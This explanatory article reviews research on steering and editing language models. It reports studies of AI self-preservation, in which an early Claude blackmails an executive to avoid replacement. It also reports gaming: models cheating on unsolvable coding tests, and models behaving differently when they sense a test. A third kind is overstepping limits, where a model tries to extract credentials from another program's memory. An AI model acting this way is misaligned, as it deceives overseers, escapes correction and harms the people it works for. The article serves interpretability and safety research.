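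To tell them apart, the researchers would have to measure how much awareness was left, which they couldn't do well because their probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. They also couldn't steer much harder to see whether the effect grew, because the strength they used, 0.1, was already roughly the maximum that kept garbled and otherwise strange outputs negligible. On this scale, 1.0 equals the average length of an activation in the middle layer.

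Counting how often a model mentions tests doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* studied models that researchers had trained to use Python type hints (notes in code giving the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. The researchers regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they could no longer detect mentions of a test. The models still used type hints more often in tests, with a gap of 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller replication.

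Evaluation awareness may involve distinct beliefs that affect behaviour differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between a model that thinks the user is testing its abilities and one that thinks the user is testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its abilities were being tested. Steering that suppresses both beliefs could therefore have a small overall effect because two larger effects partly cancel out.

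Researchers can clearly judge whether steering worked when they know in advance how the model would behave in real use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that described it as using type hints in tests but not in real use, and then trained it further to behave that way. With a steering vector made from the model before this training, they got the trained model to write code in tests as it did in real use. This is good evidence that steering against evaluation awareness can work. But type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers added on purpose, and a model's tendency to misbehave may be harder to isolate.

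Sometimes a simpler change to the system prompt is enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that deleting instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models.

A model might also notice the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven open models to report when someone had added a steering vector. The models detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts they had not seen in this training, with no false alarms on ordinary inputs. The training did not make them better at resisting steering, and on a test of factual questions, steering affected them more than before. Testers therefore can't assume that a model won't notice steering, though the result doesn't show that Claude does, because these models were specially trained to detect it.

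Evaluation awareness remains a problem in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always put it into words.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

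Evaluation awareness mainly matters to people who test models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looks for concepts that influence misbehaviour itself. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories.

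The researchers first checked that the vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

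In the main experiment's scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector was also active without steering, and its activity spiked as the model reasoned about how little time it had and decided on blackmail. Together, these two findings are better evidence that the vector influences the decision than either is alone.

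The two vectors had similar effects on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Adding desperation made the model cheat more often, by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and adding calm made it cheat less. Subtracting calm also increased cheating, and the model had outbursts in capital letters. Adding desperation increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Someone monitoring only the text would miss the desperation in those cases, so tracking the vector could be useful even without steering.

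The size of the effect is harder to control. Steering moderately towards "anger" increased blackmail, but steering strongly made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A developer who saw only the blackmail rate would conclude that more anger had improved the model. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. These effects make sense in hindsight, but an emotion's name doesn't reliably predict what its vector will do. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for positive emotions made that model take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions made it take fewer.

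A small replication suggests that the effect isn't specific to Claude. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail scenario with Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail 86% of the time without steering. Adding desperation raised this to 89%, subtracting calm raised it to 91%, and adding calm lowered it to 82%. These changes are in the expected direction but too small to be useful, and the high baseline left little room for an increase.

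Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail, so the experiment didn't fix a fault in a product, but it does give developers something to try. If desperation makes a model cheat, they could train it not to associate failing software tests with desperation, as Anthropic suggests.

### Keeping a chatbot in character

Some interventions target broader tendencies than a single emotion. *The Assistant Axis* describes earlier research which found that chatbots' refusals depend largely on one direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses directions for traits such as sycophancy to monitor changes in a model's personality. *The Assistant Axis* examines whether a whole character, the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play, also corresponds to a direction.

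The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a leviathan, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. For steering, they used an axis calculated by subtracting the average activation for the roles from the default assistant's average activation.

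A chatbot can drift along this axis without anyone trying to manipulate it. The researchers had other AI models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant's usual position while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in their position.

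Drift from the assistant character makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't determine it. The further a model's first reply was from that character, the more often the model answered a harmful question in the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the axis measures only how far the model is from its usual character, and not how bad the new character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

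The researchers used capping along this axis to limit drift. In both Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the best setting reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. This is a large improvement, but many harmful responses remain. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, and a 60% reduction in even the lowest rate leaves a success rate of about 26%. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so results on new ones could be somewhat worse.

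They then replayed several long conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening an AI mind and said their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality, while the capped model was more measured and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a simulated user in distress told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed this. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were ideal. The replays also reused the original user messages, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the capped model.

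Of the interventions on chatbots described here, capping has the best evidence of selectivity, because the researchers measured general abilities as well as the behaviour they wanted to reduce. The threshold also provides a clear way to adjust the intervention's strength. But the threshold they chose is roughly the default assistant's average position, so capping must also alter many ordinary replies that have not drifted. Yoo and colleagues also found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

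None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning. The researchers leave open how a company could run capping in a product and whether preventing drift during training would be better.

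## Does the explanation predict what an intervention will do?

Developers can run three of the four tests of precision by measuring what an intervention did. The fourth, prediction, is the hardest because they have to say beforehand what the intervention will do. They have only an explanation of the feature or direction to base this on, and it is often just a label. Labels can be unreliable. For example, reducing the "nervous" emotion vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to more blackmail.

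### Two features for green

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the features active on this prompt, A and B, looked interchangeable. Both responded most strongly to code that mentions green, directly raised the probability of words for green, and lay in the middle layers. But suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A left it unchanged.

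Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and by the words it pushes the output towards directly. Neither description covers the features in later layers through which it affects the output. Goel and colleagues therefore looked at which later features each one feeds into. The raw strength of such a connection is a dot product:

connection = (direction the earlier feature adds) · (direction the later feature reads)

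A strong connection between two features makes no difference if they are never active together, so the researchers also weighted each connection by statistics on how its two features occur together in real text.

Feature A mainly fed into features for hex codes, the notation in which web designers write green as 00FF00. Feature B fed into features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". These connections explain why only B affected the answer about grass. They also imply that A should matter when the model has to produce a hex code, which the label "green" alone would not suggest. When the researchers suppressed A and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

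To find out whether this works more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the position of the correct feature:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

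A score of 0 is perfect, and a random order would average 0.5.

| What Claude Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Its score of 0.446 puts the correct feature at an average position of 2.3 in a group of four. Downstream features helped modestly, with a score of 0.355, or an average position of 2.1. Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, though, so ordinary cases may be easier.

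The method also helped with a case that matters for safety. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and tested whether amplifying any of them would change this. Most fed into features about discussing desperation, and only one into features about acting on it. Amplifying that one made the model blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. This is a single case from a preliminary note, but it shows how a developer who chose the wrong feature could end up monitoring talk about desperation instead of the tendency to act on it.

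### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

Even the right feature can have an unexpected effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active intermittently throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

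When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this feature, the model searched less for credentials, as one might expect from the label. It didn't consider the other program's memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means. The model also searched less when they amplified the feature, although one might expect it to search more, because it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that garble the text.

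According to Astral Codex Ten's guide, blocking the features for security risks made the model more aggressive, because it could no longer recognise an action as a risk it should avoid. The system card doesn't report this result, and suppressing the features had the opposite effect in the credential search. The card does state that such features can inhibit bad behaviour in some contexts, so this outcome is possible, but Anthropic's published experiment is not evidence for it.

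In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad action and stronger amplification reduced it again. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and a negative judgement of it, so that a small push makes the idea more prominent while a large push triggers a refusal. In support of this, the researchers found that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, though two unrelated directions in such a large space would usually be closer to 0.

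The researchers could also partly explain the odd effect of positive emotions, but only after seeing it. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting, and it then took more destructive actions. They also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so an accurate prediction for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

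### Vectors that work on only some inputs

A vector can have the expected effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions, using Llama 2 7B and a 14B version of Qwen 1.5. For each question they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's preference for the target answer:

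preference = score of the target answer − score of the other answer

They then fitted a straight line through the seven results. A positive slope means the vector works, and a negative slope means it pushes the model the wrong way. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide these failures. If steering raises the preference by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40, the average still rises by 0.8.

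Part of the variation came from an irrelevant detail, the letter assigned to the target answer. Some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B, although the researchers had balanced the letters in the data. When they changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, the vectors usually still worked, but on average less well. The vectors transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

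These models are old, but newer ones have a related problem. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept well but consistently steer against it. They calculated each vector as a difference of means at the output of a single attention head. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector for seeking wealth distinguished a wealth-seeking answer from its alternative in 97% of random pairs. But adding the vector made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less, and the effect grew steadily with the steering strength. A developer can correct this problem by reversing the vector's sign, unlike the failures on individual inputs.

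Torop and colleagues found three inverted vectors for each of five concepts in each of three models. They picked the strongest ones they could find, so the result shows that such vectors exist in all 15 combinations but not how common they are.

Torop and colleagues also tried to predict which vectors are inverted. They added a vector at one head and measured how the activations changed at later heads that detect the same concept. If those heads registered less of the concept, they classified the vector as inverted. This classification was correct for 82% of 90 vectors, half of which were inverted, and didn't require the model to generate any text. They then used the same measurement to correct the signs in an established method that steers many heads at once, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. They don't claim to know why a vector is inverted.

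One likely reason for such failures is the cookbook problem from the toy network. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for linear directions as overwhelming, but notes that a vector derived from a limited set of examples can also capture other things that happen to occur with the concept.

Steering can work well even if the researcher hasn't found the direction the network uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added perpendicular components to steering vectors and found that the vectors still worked almost as well. Many different vectors can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which of them, if any, the network uses. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts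 in a small Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder's features for the same concepts. The matching feature was among the vector's top 20 components in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors, the autoencoder's features, or both may fail to capture the model's concepts.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

An explanation of where in a network something happens should predict where an intervention will work. Researchers have argued about whether this is true since 2022, mostly using facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

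Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts in GPT-2 XL with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every activation.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually can't answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the recorded activations.

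If restoring an activation brings back "Seattle", it carries information about the fact. The effect is

tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs work like a lookup table, where the key is the subject and the value is the information stored about it.

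They tested this by changing an entry in the table. The MLP's final step multiplies a key k by a matrix of weights W to get a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changed the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k = (1, 0). Every key then receives the change v* − Wk multiplied by its own first number. The key (0, 1) keeps its old value, and (0.5, 0.5) receives half of the change. C adjusts the edit so that it disturbs common keys as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 facts, this method, called ROME (rank-one model editing), produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

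The result fit the explanation, but an edit could also work in places where the fact isn't stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility one fact at a time.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

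One reason to be careful with these percentages is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used other editing methods and tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across all these conditions, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

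"Does Localization Inform Editing?" offers the explanation that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through the network, but that doesn't establish where to intervene. The paper concludes that better understanding of a network "may not always translate" into better ways to change it, but calls it unlikely that interpretability would never help with editing.

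*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that researchers had identified as the location of truthfulness. The best possible edits at those heads were about as effective as optimising the whole model, but the best possible edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. If an edit works everywhere, its success in one place isn't evidence that the concept is located there.

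### Better explanations of facts, and better tests

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem was the kind of explanation used. Causal tracing finds components that affect the output. Many of these components only extract a fact the model has already looked up and put it into the form the question requires. Editing them might change the model's answers to one kind of question but leave the fact available for others.

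The researchers wanted to edit the lookup itself. They trained probes at every layer to read an athlete's sport, and noted the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Those layers presumably add the sport to the athlete's representation. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, so that the models would associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, random components and the whole model.

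The researchers also tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions, because asking for the sport in the same words as in training was too easy. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to these questions, beating the other methods by more than 40%. In another test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Probes also showed that the early layers of models edited using causal tracing still contained the old sport for almost every athlete.

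This is evidence that a better explanation can predict where an edit will last. But it is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing, since edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. The advantage also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most edit locations worked about equally well. On a more varied set of facts, relearning was so hard after every kind of edit that the test couldn't show a difference between them.

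More recent studies suggest that ROME doesn't work as explained. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting edits, gives an example. Before any edit, a model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of that answer appeared among its ten most likely words at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the entry in a lookup table, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

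*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME hides old facts without erasing them. Earlier researchers had treated the edited models' excess attention, or "overattention", as a side effect, but the new study concludes that it is how the edits work. When the researchers blocked one set of weights, the same set for every edit, ROME could not make its edits work through other weights. Overattention also explains why edits have such limited consequences. A model that had really learned that the capital of France is Lyon should use that fact in all related answers, but edited models don't.

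The usual measures of success can miss such problems. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated questions. A model that has been edited to give a certain birthplace for someone shouldn't give the same place when asked where the person was not born. The study concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts, such as giving the edited answer even when the question is negated.

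Finer explanations may still help. *SCAN* (2026) chooses which components to edit by tracing the circuit for each fact in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, instead of choosing a whole layer. After 1,000 consecutive edits, it outperformed the other methods on almost all measures, with near-perfect scores. About half of the important components in its circuits were at the last token of the prompt, rather than the last token of the subject, where ROME makes its edits. SCAN's edits would also have to pass tests with negated questions and relearning to show that they changed what the model knows.

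### Hewitt's counterexamples

Even when they intervene at the right location, developers usually rely on two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, that a vector's length expresses intensity and that directions add together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed vectors that violate both.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector, v, to steer a language model for four tasks, one of which was writing in a negative tone. The task the model performed depended only on the strength at which the vector was added. Adding v at strength α₁ steered for the first task alone, at strength α₂ for the second alone, and so on. A developer who had tested only α₁ would expect α₂ to produce a stronger or weaker version of the same behaviour.

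A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose two behaviours depend on the amount c of a direction as follows:

X = ReLU(c − 1) − 2 ReLU(c − 3)

Y = ReLU(c − 3)

At c = 3, X is 2 and Y is 0. At c = 5, X is 0 and Y is 2. The later layers of a real network contain many thousands of such steps, so training can find a vector that triggers different steps when applied at different strengths.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for its own task. Their sum steered for an unrelated third task. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine controls, for example by adding a vector for honesty to one for politeness after testing each separately.

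One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which adjusts all the numbers in a vector until the model behaves as required, and this may produce directions that the model never uses by itself. Because the hypothesis is about how networks represent their own concepts, odd results along an artificial direction might not count against it.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider the usual vectors more natural. The average of many activations is itself an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better than differences of means and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist that excludes the counterexamples, but says that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should provide it.

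The argument from performance is the weakest part of this reply. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that a vector can steer well without being the only one that does, so good steering doesn't make a vector natural. But even if the objection is right, the usual vectors can fail too. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors were ordinary differences of means, and the "unsafe and risky code" feature came from a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, adding more of the direction could reduce the behaviour. These failures are milder than Hewitt's, but they contradict the same assumption.

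A definition of "natural" could require that the model's own activations vary along the direction when the concept changes, and that steering stay within the range of that variation. Hewitt's first experiment would then count against the hypothesis only if all four strengths fell within that range.

Hewitt doesn't deny that linear methods often work, or that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments prove that badly behaved vectors exist, but they don't show that a developer is likely to come across one by accident. Hewitt's advice is to stop relying on linearity, to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to put the effort into thorough evaluations.

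### Test models that are too easy to read

Evaluations also have a weakness, because researchers often check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer by testing it on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known quirk. Examples include the model that used type hints in tests and the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may make models unusually easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after such fine-tuning. It subtracted the old activations from the new ones on the first few tokens of random text. When steered with this difference, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data, even though the input was unrelated to that data.

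In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods and two base models to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Some methods fine-tuned a finished model on examples or documents. A more realistic method worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's original training.

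A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four interpretability methods, including steering with activation differences. In the steering test, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk read the steered text and guessed the quirk.

The results varied widely between models that behaved almost the same. The more realistic training usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering and for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Otherwise, a training method that made one quirk easy to find often made another hard to find, and the ranking of the methods also changed between base models. Chance differences in training probably don't explain this, because shuffling the training data made little difference for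 the one quirk where the researchers tried it.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of one that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the original models, but in only 16.3% of attempts on the distilled ones. The researchers suggest this is because the distilled models learn the quirk from fairly normal text, which doesn't leave the traces that unnatural training data does.

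All the models had about a billion weights, and the quirks were much simpler than deception, so the numbers may not apply to large chatbots. But the finding limits what a developer can conclude from any single test model. For instance, Hua and colleagues made a model behave as if it were in real use, but their success might have depended on how they had trained it to tell real use from testing. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models with several quirks and training methods, including distilled ones, and making sure the models show each quirk equally strongly. Most of their best results also required a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk. Developers often have no such copy for behaviour that develops during a chatbot's ordinary training.

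## Does steering by concept beat a good prompt or ordinary fine-tuning?

Developers can't reliably predict what an intervention will do from an explanation of the network, so they have to measure the result and compare it with what simpler methods achieve. In most published comparisons, a good prompt steers better than a direction that researchers found by looking for a concept. Vectors that an algorithm fits to the desired behaviour steer nearly as well as prompts, and sometimes better, but they usually come with less of an explanation.

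### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives all the methods the same goal. A prompt can specify exactly three sections, while a vector made from texts with several sections can only push the model towards using sections in general. If the test counts sections, the prompt scores higher because it contained more information.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the baselines as much as the new method. If a researcher tries ten layers and twenty strengths for a vector but writes the competing prompt in a minute, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a plain instruction against sycophancy made one model more sycophantic, while a prompt with ten worked examples nearly eliminated sycophancy in another.

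Finally, the comparison needs separate scores for the target behaviour, the quality of the text and the model's general ability. Suppose a seaside hotel wants its chatbot to mention the sea while it answers guests' questions. A judge grades each reply from 0 to 2 for mentioning the sea, answering the question and fluency, and combines the grades with the harmonic mean. The hotel also gives the model 100 general knowledge questions. With invented numbers, the results might be:

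| Method | Sea | Answer | Fluency | Combined | Knowledge questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Careful prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Steering vector | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 60 |

The vector scores highest for mentioning the sea, but the careful prompt has a higher overall score. If the vector had been compared only with the hasty prompt, it would have looked like a clear success. The combined score also leaves out the knowledge questions, so a vector could get perfect grades for its replies and still make the model answer a quarter fewer of those questions correctly.

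Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write in *Steering LLMs?* that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a direction represents a concept, since a direction could do so and still steer less well than a prompt. It matters little to a developer, who can use the training the model already has.

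### AxBench

The best-known comparison is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It tests methods for detecting a concept in a text from the model's activations and for steering the model to include the concept in its replies. The tests use the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each set of tests covers 500 concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

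In the steering task, the model receives everyday instructions such as "Write a poem" and must include a concept such as baseball in its reply. For the prompt baseline, another language model writes an instruction to always incorporate the concept. GPT-4o gives each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for incorporating the concept, following the everyday instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

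Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the original scores for layer 20 of both models:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. ReFT-r1 fits a single steering vector by gradient descent to make the steered model more likely to produce a set of example replies.

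Prompting scored highest on both models. Full fine-tuning came close on the small model, but on the larger one prompting scored almost 80% higher than LoRA and more than five times as high as the SAE features. Even prompting got only a little over half of the possible 2 points, so none of these methods could reliably insert a concept without making the output worse in some other way.

On the detection task, difference of means was among the best methods, while SAEs were again not competitive. So the same kind of vector can detect a concept well but steer towards it badly. The inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues are another example.

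SAEs did surprisingly poorly, given that the concepts came from their own features. Inaccurate descriptions of those features may be part of the reason. If a feature is described as "baseball" but actually promotes words for sports equipment, AxBench counts the resulting replies as failures. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise the benchmark for taking its concepts from feature descriptions instead of defining behaviours explicitly.

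AxBench is also a limited test of fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte's version has 72 training examples per concept, while a company changing a product's behaviour can collect many thousands. The result shows only that a prompt is hard to beat when there is little data, as is often the case.

Two months after AxBench, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs, which it had used to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Linear probes did better than classifiers built from SAE features, especially on kinds of messages missing from the training data. The team decided to give SAEs a lower priority. Its experiments tested detection rather than steering, so they support AxBench's steering results only indirectly.

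### Choosing better features

Some researchers replied that AxBench had tested the wrong features. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that the texts that activate a feature show what it responds to, which may differ from what it makes the model write. They scored each feature on how well it captures patterns in the input and on how much it affects the output, and found that few features score highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect on the output. The two features for green show the same problem, since only one of them changed the answer about grass.

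Jørgensen and Hansen built on this idea and used labelled data to match features to concepts. Their texts came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever the share exceeded a threshold. They then compared the predictions with the real tags:

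F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of posts flagged by a feature that have the tag, and recall is the share of posts with the tag that the feature flags. A feature for sport would have high recall for baseball but low precision, while a feature for one baseball team would have high precision but low recall. Both would get a low F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted this score for how common each tag was, dropped rare tags as well as features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

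Researchers tested each matched feature on 20 instructions from AxBench at strengths from 100 to 575, and chose the best strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still scored below prompting.

The improvement is real, but the task was also easier. In AxBench, every method has to produce a given set of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen began with a large set of tags and kept those for which the SAE had a good feature. Their method doesn't help a hotel that wants its chatbot to mention the sea if the sea is not among the tags they kept. Using labels also gives up an SAE's main advantage, which is that it finds concepts without them. A developer who already has labelled texts can use them to make a vector directly.

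### Vectors fitted by gradient descent

Difference of means, ReFT-r1 and the vectors of Wu and colleagues' second paper of 2025 all end in the same operation, adding one vector at one layer. They differ only in how they choose its numbers. That second paper introduced a training method called RePS, which uses pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without, and adjusts the vector until the model prefers the right one. In Heyman and Vandeputte's table, such a vector scores 0.606 on the smaller Gemma model and 0.892 on the larger one. On the larger model, the three ways of choosing a vector therefore score

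difference of means 0.322 < ReFT-r1 0.630 < RePS 0.892

The prompt still scores higher, at 1.075, but the gap has shrunk by about three quarters. Much of the weakness of simple steering vectors in AxBench therefore came from how researchers calculated them, and adding a vector can work much better than the original ranking suggested.

This is one of the results behind Hewitt's preference for gradient descent, along with Hewitt's own study *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*.

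A difference of means describes how the network's activations differ between two sets of texts, and the researcher hopes that adding this difference will change the output. Gradient descent adjusts the vector at every step according to its measured effect on the output, so unlike a difference of means, it can account for how later layers will process the vector.

But a fitted vector explains less, because training rewards any vector that produces the right replies, whether or not the network normally uses that direction for the concept. A developer who uses a fitted vector gets better test results but has little basis for predicting what the vector will do on untested inputs. This disadvantage may be smaller than it seems, because many labelled vectors don't behave as their labels suggest either.

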